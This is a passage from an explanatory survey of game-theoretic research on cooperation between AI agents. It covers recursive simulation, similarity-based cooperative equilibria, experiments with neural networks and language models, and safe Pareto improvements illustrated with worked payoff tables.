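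The solution is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too. With probability *p*, a device simulates the whole situation, including the device itself. With probability 1 − *p*, it stops, and the agents at that level must act at once. Their actions go on a record that the agents one level up see before they act, and so on up to the real agents, who see the full record. Only the real agents' actions count for the payoffs. As with the ε-grounded FairBot, a 1% chance of stopping at each level gives 100 levels on average.

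This is a repeated game in a different form. The agents in the deepest simulation play the first round and the real agents play the last. No agent can tell whether it is in a simulation that others are observing. If the rounds are numbered from 0, the chance that round *t* is the real one is *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*), which is proportional to the round's weight, *p*ᵗ, in a repeated game with discount factor *p*. Kovarik and colleagues proved that the two games are strategically equivalent, meaning that every combination of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both, once the repeated game's payoffs are scaled by 1 − *p*.

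For example, suppose both agents use grim trigger, so they cooperate unless the record shows a defection. An agent that defects gets 4 if it is real, which has probability 1 − *p*. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and the real agents get 1 each. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. This is no more than the 3 from cooperating if *p* is at least 1/3, which is also the threshold for the discount factor in the repeated game.

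The equivalence holds for any number of players, so the folk theorem also applies, along with its drawbacks. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent can force the other to accept an unfair pattern, such as being the only one to cooperate whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because all players would have to agree to use it and would agree only if they expected to gain. That makes outcomes worse than the default less likely, but the players would still have to choose among many better ones.

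A strict limit on the number of simulations also undermines cooperation. Agents that see the maximum number know that they are real, so they defect. Agents one level below can foresee this and defect too, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the same reasoning leads agents at every level, down to the deepest, to defect.

The most demanding assumption is that agents cannot distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this is realistic. Alice and Bob each authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads a list of earlier simulated donations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her own computer and donates what the top-level programs choose. Unless her system has a security flaw, the programs cannot tell which run is real. If they instead had to send the money from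 their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues also show that the equivalence holds from the viewpoint of an agent inside the game, under most standard rules for how strongly it should believe that it is simulated.

### Cooperating on the basis of one number

Agents may be able to cooperate with much less information than a simulation provides. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies designers who each submit a policy that receives only one number before it acts, a measure of how different the two policies are. A mediator could supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base. Using a single number avoids a practical problem with program games, where a neural network would have to take as input another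 network at least as large as itself.

The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise. Suppose the number is the distance between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each policy and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate.

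If designer 1 lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, for some *x* up to 1/2, the distance becomes *x*. Designer 1's policy then cooperates only if the noise is at most 1 − 2*x*, so it defects with probability 2*x*. The other policy cooperates if the noise is at most 1 − *x*, so it defects with probability *x*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other defects. Designer 1's payoff is therefore 3 + 2*x* − 3*x* = 3 − *x*, which is less than the original 3. Lowering the threshold further does not help, and raising it only makes the other policy defect more.

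More generally, suppose each player gets *G* from mutual cooperation and loses *G* when the other defects, while defecting still gains a player 1. When *G* is at least 2, two of these threshold policies are in equilibrium if their thresholds are equal and between 0 and 1, or if both thresholds are at most 0, so that both players always defect. When both thresholds are 1/2, each player cooperates half the time.

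The kind of noise also matters. If the noise follows a bell curve and *G* is 2, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the curve's centre, so the policies cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also proved a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. But that measure may be contrived. For example, it may treat two particular policies as identical even though they act differently.

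More natural measures lead to fairer outcomes. Suppose a game is symmetric, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from the two actions. Suppose also that the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about policies that are very different. Then an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. If the payoffs in such an equilibrium differed, the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This is a rare case in the lab's work where a method for reaching cooperation also narrows down the choice of equilibrium.

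### Can learning agents find these equilibria?

To test this, the researchers built a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which neural networks have to learn what cooperating and defecting involve. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The two networks took turns learning to respond as well as possible to each other.

Without preparation, the networks generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is useful only if the other player already has one, so neither network would benefit from learning it first.

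In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. The researchers then trained the networks against each other, and 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs usually differed very little, as one would expect from the theorem on fair outcomes.

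These experiments show that cooperation can survive further selfish training once agents have learned the basic pattern, but not that agents would discover the pattern unaided. Even the prepared networks, which cooperated almost fully at first, later cooperated less. The preparation may also work less well in other games, because learning to recognise random opponents does not teach an agent to recognise a trained opponent that defects.

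### Language models and similarity scores

The 2023 paper took the measure of difference as given. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) explores ways to compute it for language models and how the models respond to it. The researchers told nine models that they were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions for each score.

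Six of the models always defected at a similarity score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose roughly at random throughout. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a difference instead of a similarity.

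Many models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turned this into an equilibrium concept in which a player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability *b*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player that switches from cooperating to defecting expects *b* + 4(1 − *b*) = 4 − 3*b* instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if *b* is at least 1/3. The calculation is the same as for grim trigger, with *b* in place of the discount factor.

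In the 2023 model, a designer who made their policy defect more also raised the number that the other policy received. Kundu and colleagues, however, computed their scores by comparing models' answers on existing tests, such as moral dilemmas and science questions. A designer could instruct a model to defect in this one game without changing those answers, and so exploit an opponent that relies on the score.

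The choice of test had little or no effect on how much the models cooperated, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were pure noise. Three models cooperated at least sometimes when told that a score existed but was unavailable. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they tended to rate each other as very similar, and they cooperated more consistently than with the computed scores.

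Duclaux and colleagues, who are outside the lab, cite the one-number model as a motivation for their work on partial transparency, in which a designer controls what agents can learn about each other.

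## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and when does one exist?

Players who disagree about how a game would end by default may reject every fixed compromise, as in the example of Chicken where each expected to dare while the other swerved. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change the players make to the game so that the outcome is at least as good for each of them as whatever would have happened in the original. They therefore do not have to agree on what would have happened.

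### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and a desert between them where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army or send only its leader, so it has four actions: Demand with Military (DM), Refrain with Military (RM), Demand with Leader (DL) and Refrain with Leader (RL). A country that plays RM gives up the desert but defends its own borders.

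| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both military actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, meaning that they give a country a higher payoff whatever its opponent does. Against an armed opponent, an unarmed country gets −5 and an armed one gets at least −3. Against an unarmed opponent, an armed country gets 5 and an unarmed one gets at most 2. Removing the dominated actions leaves the reduced game, which is the upper left quarter of the table. It resembles Chicken, because each country wants to demand the desert while the other refrains, but they fight a war if both demand it.

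The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions, led by Alice and Bob. Each commission is a representative, meaning that it plays the game on its country's behalf. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgment but cannot predict it, and even two excellent strategists may both demand the desert. As in Chicken, the parliaments may be unable to agree on a fixed outcome, because each may expect its own commission to get a payoff of 2.

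The parliaments can agree on new instructions instead. Each forbids its commission to raise an army, which leaves only DL and RL. Each also tells its commission to treat a clash between the two unarmed leaders as if it were war. The commissions then play for these payoffs:

| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

A parliament could arrange this by paying its commission according to the table. The numbers are the same as in the military part of the original game, so the commissions should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert. Each commission counts this as −3, but each country really gets 1. In every other case, each country gets what it would have got by default.

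Suppose the commissions play the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert with probability 1/4. By default, war breaks out one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 3/4. Under the new instructions, the commissions still clash one time in 16, but each country then gets 1 instead of −3. This raises its expected payoff by 1/4, to 1.

The argument for the new instructions does not depend on this prediction. If the commissions would clash by default, each country gets 1 instead of losing 3, and otherwise nothing changes. Each country therefore gains 4*c* on average, where *c* is the probability of a clash by default. The parliaments can accept the new instructions without knowing *c* or agreeing on it.

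Banning armies would not be enough by itself. If the commissions pursued their countries' real payoffs, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country whose commission would have won 2 by default would then be worse off, even though the equal split may look fair. Making the commissions dislike the harmless clash preserves their bargaining positions. A surrogate goal similarly gives an agent something to lose that its owner does not mind losing.

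### The definition

To state the idea formally, let *G* be the original game and *u* the original players' payoffs. The players may give their representatives a different game, *H*, which uses some or all of the actions in *G* and may assign new payoffs for the representatives to pursue. Write Π(*G*) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in *G*, and Π(*H*) for the outcome they would reach in *H*. Then *H* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

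*u*(Π(*H*)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty,

where the inequality must hold for every player. The improvement is strict if at least one player also has a positive probability of being better off. Both sides of the inequality use *u*. The payoffs assigned to the representatives influence which outcome they reach, but the players judge that outcome by their own payoffs.

The definition requires certainty, which makes it much stricter than a comparison of averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider players who cannot assign probabilities to what their representatives will do, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. Such a player may have several theories of how the representatives think, and an SPI must be at least as good as the default under every one of them.

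The Prisoner's Dilemma also has an SPI, though a less interesting one. If the representatives are certain to defect by default, the players can safely improve on that outcome by telling both to cooperate. The Demand Game is harder because nobody knows what the representatives would do by default.

This definition covers only changes to the representatives' actions and payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines an SPI more broadly as any way of replacing the players' programs that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original programs were. For example, the new programs could check which actions the old ones would have chosen and switch to a better outcome if those actions were wasteful.

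### Two assumptions about how representatives play

Nobody can be certain of an improvement without making assumptions about the representatives. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two, one about dominated actions and one about isomorphic games.

Under the dominance assumption, representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from a game does not change how they play. The assumption is reasonable if they play the game once and cannot make further commitments, but less so if they can make such commitments or will meet again, because a dominated action, such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can then be sensible.

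Oesterheld and Conitzer do not extend the assumption to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some other action and sometimes worse. The order in which these are removed can affect which actions remain, whereas removing strictly dominated actions leaves the same reduced game in any order.

Another extension removes actions that are strictly dominated only by a mixed strategy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested this on random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, generating 50,000 games of each size. The number of games with an SPI rose by 11.3% to 53.4%, depending on what kinds of change the players could make.

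The isomorphism assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way once no dominated actions are left. Two games are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second by relabelling actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. In symbols, a relabelling Φ is an isomorphism from *G* to *H* if there are numbers *m*ᵢ > 0 and *b*ᵢ for each player *i* such that

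*v*ᵢ(Φ(*a*)) = *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*) + *b*ᵢ

for every outcome *a*, where *v*ᵢ is the payoff assigned to player *i*'s representative in *H*. In the Demand Game, Φ turns DM into DL and RM into RL, every *m*ᵢ is 1 and every *b*ᵢ is 0.

Some games have symmetries that make this assumption harder to state. For example, rock-paper-scissors stays the same if you replace rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. If representatives had to respect every isomorphism, one that played rock would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that the representatives' play follows at least one of the isomorphisms between two games. The players do not need to know which one, because if one isomorphism makes every outcome at least as good for everyone, all the others do too.

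To show that the two assumptions are compatible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book. Each page describes a reduced game and recommends an action, and no two of the games are isomorphic. To play any game, a representative removes the dominated actions, finds the page whose game is isomorphic to what remains, and translates the recommended action back into the original game. Representatives who use such books satisfy both assumptions. The recommendations could be anything, including actions that lead to war, so the assumptions do not require the representatives to reach an equilibrium, let alone a good one.

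### Linking the outcomes of two games

Both assumptions relate the outcome of one game to that of another, but neither lets us predict the outcome of a particular game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a relation an outcome correspondence and write it *G* ~Φ *H*. It means that if the representatives would reach outcome *a* in *G*, they would reach an outcome in the set Φ(*a*) in *H*. If Φ(*a*) is empty, *a* never happens in *G*. If Φ(*a*) contains every outcome of *H*, we learn nothing about the outcome of *H* from knowing that *a* would happen in *G*.

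Correspondences can be reversed and chained. In the Demand Game, the dominance assumption links the full game to its military part, and the isomorphism assumption links the military part to the unarmed game. Chaining these links gives the following correspondence.

| Default outcome | Outcome under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
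|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country is worse off in any row, so the new instructions are an SPI. They are a strict SPI if war has any chance of happening by default.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a game *H* is an SPI on *G* if and only if some outcome correspondence from *G* to *H* never leads from an outcome to one that is worse for any player. If such a correspondence exists, *H* is clearly an SPI. For the converse, suppose *H* is an SPI, and let Φ(*a*) contain every outcome of *H* that is at least as good as *a* for all players. Because *H* is an SPI, whenever the representatives' outcome in *G* is *a*, their outcome in *H* belongs to Φ(*a*), so Φ is an outcome correspondence of the required kind.

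The proof implies that anyone who claims a change is safe must be relying on some belief about how play in the two games is related, which others can ask them to state. In later work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld simplify the theory by building the two assumptions into the definition. Apart from some simple cases, they define an SPI as a game whose reduced form is isomorphic to that of the original, with outcomes that are never worse for any player and sometimes better.

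### Making the instructions binding

If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia would do best to keep its own and get 5. Each parliament's instructions must therefore depend on the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer use program games for this, adding a command to the programming language that tells the representative to play a given game and lets it decide how. The player who writes the program does not need to understand how the representative chooses.

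In the Demand Game, both parliaments could submit the same program. Under this program, the commission plays the unarmed game with the new payoffs if the other country's program is identical, and plays DM otherwise. A country that submits anything else faces DM and can get at most 0, by playing RM. If both submit the program, each country gets 0, 1 or 2, so neither gains by deviating.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that for every SPI, there is a program equilibrium in which the representatives play it, provided that the default gives each player, on average, at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Whether self-interested players would choose that equilibrium over others is a separate question. Instead of submitting programs, the players could sign a joint contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed. Contracts with human representatives could set their pay, while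 software agents might take their goals from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can check.

Changing a representative's preferences can itself also be a form of commitment. In 1990 Werner Raub, building on earlier work by Amartya Sen, studied players who do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each tells its representative to prefer cooperating if the other representative cooperates and defecting if the other defects. If both players do so, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Raub's players know that they would both defect by default, whereas the parliaments in the Demand Game do not know the default. The parliaments commit through the conditional programs and change the commissions' preferences only to keep the strategic problem the same.

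This method works only if each side can tell what the other's representative is really trying to achieve. Bobbesia could publicly instruct Bob to fear the harmless clash while privately assuring him that nobody would mind one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue that ruling this out takes a lot of insight into how the representative makes decisions, insight that seems unattainable when people with a stake in the outcome decide in their own minds. They therefore developed other methods, including token games, that rely on promises whose violation others can detect by watching the game.

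### When only one player can commit

Sometimes one player can bring about an SPI without the other's help, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral SPI. In their example, the Complicated Temptation Game, two players each send a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. The robots do better if they choose the same project, but the players disagree about which is better.

The robots also share a resource. Player 2's robot manages it and can control access tightly (C) or leave access free (F). Player 1's robot can give in to the temptation to steal the resource (T) or refrain (R). These are the payoffs in the 2021 version of the paper. The number after each letter indicates the project.

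| | F1 | F2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **T2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **R1** | 3, 5 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Stealing dominates refraining for player 1, which eliminates R1 and R2. Tight control then dominates free access for player 2. The reduced game is the upper right quarter, where the robots still have to settle on a project.

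If player 1 forbids its robot to steal, free access becomes better for player 2, and the robots play in the lower left quarter. Both players are better off there if the robots choose the same projects as they would have chosen by default. But the robots might choose differently, because player 1's payoffs in the two quarters are not isomorphic. If they would have chosen Project 1 by default but now choose Project 2, player 2 gets 3 instead of 4. If they switch from Project 2 to Project 1, player 1 gets 3 instead of 4.

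Player 1 prevents this by also changing what its robot pursues. It tells the robot to value the four outcomes in the lower left quarter at 2, 1, 1 and 4, as in the upper right. Each of player 2's payoffs in the lower left is already 1 higher than its counterpart in the upper right, so player 2's robot needs no new instructions. The two quarters are now isomorphic, and each outcome in the lower left is better for both players than its counterpart. Player 2 does not even need a robot, since it can choose for itself after seeing player 1's instruction.

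A player that can commit might use commitment to take more. For example, player 1 could order its robot to play R2. If player 2 gave the best reply, F2, player 1 would get 5 and player 2 would get 3. This is Stackelberg commitment, and it comes without any guarantee for player 2, who might have got 4 by default.

In the 2022 journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other player might punish a commitment it considers unfair instead of playing its best response. Here it would do so by playing C2, which leaves both players with nothing. They cite the Ultimatum game as evidence. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split.

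A player may also want to be known for resisting coercion, but that gives it no reason to resist a change that cannot hurt it. Unilateral SPIs are therefore most useful when the other player would retaliate against coercion. If the other player always plays its best response, a selfish player may do better with an ordinary Stackelberg commitment.

### How hard is it to find one?

To find an SPI, the players can first remove the dominated actions from the original game. They must then match each remaining action to an action in the full game, so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone. If all the players can change their representatives' payoffs, they can always make the new game isomorphic to the reduced one, so the hard part is finding a suitable match.

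In the Demand Game, each country has two remaining actions and can match them to two of its four actions in 12 ways, which gives 144 combinations to check. If 10 of each player's 20 actions remained, there would be about 670 billion ways for each player. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether an SPI exists under the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. The problem remains NP-complete if the SPI must be strict or unilateral. Their proof represents networks as payoff tables, so that finding an SPI requires finding a small network inside a larger one, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

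The difficulty of finding an SPI depends mainly on how many actions remain in the reduced game. If the original game has *m* actions and the reduced game has *l*, counted over all players, an algorithm can search for an SPI in on the order of *m*ˡ steps, which is polynomial in *m* if *l* is fixed.

If no actions are dominated, there is usually no safe Pareto improvement. The players have to match the actions one-to-one, so they can only shuffle the outcomes of the original game. The sum of each player's payoffs over all outcomes stays the same, so one outcome can improve for a player only if another gets worse. The only exceptions are simple cases in which a single outcome is at least as good for everyone as anything that could happen by default. Ordinary Chicken is not one of them, so the method cannot help there. It works in the Demand Game because the countries have a harmless way to quarrel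 that they would not choose on their own.

The problem becomes much easier if players can construct new actions freely. In this version, the representatives play a copy of the original game with meaningless symbols as actions. The players decide in advance how each combination of symbols maps to an outcome of the real game, or to a random mixture of outcomes. In Chicken, they could tell their representatives to play as usual, but to both swerve if both choose to dare.

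The copy is isomorphic to the original by construction. A strict SPI then exists if and only if at least one of the outcomes that might happen by default could be improved for some player without hurting another. The players only need to replace that outcome. An algorithm can check each outcome by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the players know which outcomes are possible.

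However, the representatives now need two rounds, one to choose symbols and one to carry out the result, and the extra round must not change the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it might change them in Chicken, where drivers win admiration for risking a crash.

Even with this freedom, players may have to give up some gains for safety. In one of the paper's games, the representatives might be equally likely to reach an outcome worth 4 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, or the reverse, so each player expects 2. Agreeing to play a different outcome, worth 3 to each, would be better on average for both, but it is not safe, because one of them would otherwise have got 4. No change to either default outcome can help one player without hurting the other, so any SPI leaves both outcomes as they are, and each player still expects 2.

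### Choosing a game for others to play

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extend the theory beyond players who instruct representatives. They consider a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play, and who may care about all the agents, only one of them, or something else. They call one game a safe improvement on another if the principal is certain to find the first game's outcome at least as good as the second's. The term "safe Pareto improvement" now covers the case in which the principal wants every agent to be at least as well off.

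Suppose the principal can let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give each of them $5. The better choice may depend on how they would play Chicken, which the principal may be unable to predict. Some choices don't require this prediction. In the paper's main example, one version of Chicken has an extra, dominated action. Removing this action gives a second version, and doubling every payoff in the second and adding 4 gives a third. The dominance and isomorphism assumptions match each outcome of the third version to an outcome of the first that is worse for both Alice and Bob, so the principal should prefer the third.

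The principal can start from any set of games and any assumptions about how their outcomes are related. Each assumption rules out some pairs of outcomes. A combination of outcomes, one for each game, is allowed if it contains none of the ruled-out pairs. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every allowed combination.

To illustrate what else a principal might assume, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare two games in which each player chooses High or Low. The table shows how the payoffs change from the first game to the second.

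| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 8, 8 → 9, 8 | 0, 4 → 1, 3 |
| **Low** | 4, 0 → 4, 1 | 7, 7 → 7, 7 |

Both games have one equilibrium in which both players choose High and another in which both choose Low. All the changes in payoffs favour High, so it is natural to assume that a player who would choose High in the first game would also choose it in the second. A player who would choose Low in the first game might choose either in the second.

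This is not enough to make the second game a safe improvement, because two players who would have chosen Low and got 7 each might now make mismatched choices and get 1 and 3. The second game is a safe improvement if the principal also assumes that the players always reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, which rules out such a mismatch. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this assumption questionable when a game has several equilibria.

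### What the inference rules can derive

A principal could look for safe improvements by deriving new correspondences from known ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the rules for reversing and chaining correspondences from their earlier paper, and add a rule for combining them. If one assumption implies that a game will end in *a* or *b*, and another implies that it will end in *b* or *c*, then together they imply that it will end in *b*.

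These rules are not always enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with an example adapted from Ugo Montanari, which works roughly as follows. Four games can each end in red, green, blue or grey. If any game ends in grey, they all do, and otherwise no two games end in the same colour. Three colours are too few for four games, so every game must end in grey. But the rules apply to at most three games at a time, and three games can end in red, green and blue without breaking any assumption. The rules cannot rule out those colours, so a principal who relied on them could miss a safe improvement.

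Adding more rules of this kind does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any set of rules will miss something if each rule uses only a limited number of correspondences. With arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, and so probably intractable.

The results are better for the assumptions a principal would most naturally make. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the rules derive everything that follows from the assumptions if each game's outcomes can be ranked to meet one condition. Whenever an assumption allows two pairs of outcomes from two games, it must also allow the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The ranking is unrelated to people's preferences. The dominance and isomorphism assumptions meet this condition, as do the assumptions about High and Low and about equilibria in pure strategies.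 For any finite list of games, an algorithm can then find all the safe improvements in polynomial time.

This is consistent with the earlier NP-completeness result because players in the 2021 setting can construct a vast number of games from the one they start with, so even listing the candidates may take too long. The earlier result covered only SPIs that one could derive with the 2021 rules. Oesterheld and Conitzer used their new theorem to extend it to every SPI of this type that follows from the dominance and isomorphism assumptions, however one derives it.

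They also suggest using safe improvements in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good result. When a mechanism has several equilibria, economists often judge it by its best or worst one. Suppose that mechanism A has equilibria worth 3 and 8 to the designer, and mechanism B has equilibria worth 4 and 9. B looks better by either standard, but the designer would do worse with B if participants would reach the equilibrium worth 8 under A but the one worth 4 under B. This cannot happen if B is a safe improvement on A. But many pairs of mechanisms will not be comparable in this way, just as the principal could not compare Chicken with $5 for each player.

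### Do people and machines play isomorphic games alike?

These arguments depend mostly on the isomorphism assumption. The main reason to accept it is that isomorphic games are strategically the same. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant does not change which gambles that player prefers, so the two games have the same best replies, dominated actions and equilibria. A representative that looked only at the payoffs would have no reason to treat the games differently. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten discussed a similar requirement in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection.

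However, people often consider more than the payoffs. Suppose two drivers approach a junction and face the payoffs of Chicken. If a sign gives the first driver priority, the first goes and the second stops. If the sign gives the second driver priority, they do the opposite, even though the payoffs are the same. Thomas Schelling called an equilibrium that stands out in this way a focal point.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this objection and suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game's description. The two junctions would then be different games, and the isomorphism assumption would not apply to them unless the relabelling also translated the signs. This saves the assumption but makes it apply to fewer cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not model context and assume none is relevant to the decision.

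The Demand Game shows what could go wrong. One version involves armies and the other only leaders, and the commissions may treat them differently even though their assigned payoffs are the same. Suppose by default Alice would demand the desert and Bob would back down for fear of war, which gives Aliceland 2. If Bob is bolder when he faces only an unarmed leader and a pay cut, both leaders demand the desert and Aliceland gets 1. The change was therefore not safe for Aliceland, even though the countries' total payoff did not fall.

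The 2025 framework lets a principal replace the isomorphism assumption with others that use context. For example, someone who knows about the signs could assume that whoever has priority at a junction will go. The resulting improvements are safe only if these assumptions hold, and such assumptions may be harder to justify than one based on payoffs alone.

Designers of artificial representatives can also make the isomorphism assumption true by building a program that removes the labels and puts the payoffs on a standard scale before choosing an action. Both sides would need such representatives, and each would have to be able to check the other's.

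## Can safe Pareto improvements work with ordinary promises and payments?

The parliaments in the Demand Game can safely improve on the default only if each can check what the other's commission is really trying to achieve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld removed this requirement in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, which began as a 2025 workshop paper and appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

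Sauerberg and Oesterheld use only ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises that others can check by watching the game. For example, everyone can see whether a country has broken a promise to keep its navy at home. Courts can penalise a visible breach, and a player who cares about its reputation has a reason to avoid one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think almost any outside enforcement needs this visibility. Since nobody has to inspect how a player makes decisions, the players can also play the modified game themselves instead of using representatives.

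### A dispute over a seaway

The main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Part of the seaway lies in each country's established territory, and most of it used to be unclaimed ice. Each country claims either the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), and does so either with its navy (N) or by announcement (A).

| | PN | PA | FN | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
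| **PN** | −10, −10 | 5, 0 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **PA** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **FN** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | −50, −50 | 8, −1 |
| **FA** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | −1, 8 | 2, 2 |

A country that claims the full seaway alone provokes international outrage and gets −10. PA strictly dominates both FA and FN, so the reduced game is the upper left quarter of the table. It resembles Chicken, with a war between the two navies in place of the crash.

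If each country expects to win the disputed part and get a payoff of 5, no fixed agreement will satisfy both, because their payoffs never total more than 7.

The countries can instead play a token game. Each privately writes "Navy" or "Announce" on a piece of paper, and both turn their papers over at the same time. The countries have promised in advance to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each pair of words, using a coin or another source of chance that both can see. The words have no other effect.

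| Words on the papers | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery over real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, Announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 40% FN, FA; 40% FA, FN; 20% PA, PA |
| Navy, Announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 FN, FA; 1/3 FA, FN |
| Announce, Navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 FN, FA; 2/3 FA, FN |
| Navy, Navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% PA, PA; 50% PN, PN |

In the second row, for example, the first country expects 2/3 × 8 − 1/3 = 5 and the second expects −2/3 + 1/3 × 8 = 2. In every row, a default payoff of *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the reduced game. If the countries play both games in the same way, neither can expect less than its default payoff. A country that would have won 5 still expects 5, one that would have got nothing expects 2, and if they clash, each expects 6 more than its default payoff.

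The gains come partly from outcomes the countries would never reach by default. When both claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy, the payoffs total 7, compared with 5 when both claim the disputed part and only one sends its navy. The rest of the gains come from fighting only half the time after a clash. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the reduced game, each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, which leads to war about 5.3% of the time and gives each country an expected payoff of about 1.54. Playing the token game in the same way halves the risk of war and raises each country's expected payoff to about 2.92.

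This guarantee is weaker than the one in the Demand Game because it applies to average payoffs. A country that would have won 5 for certain might now get 8 or −1, depending on the lottery.

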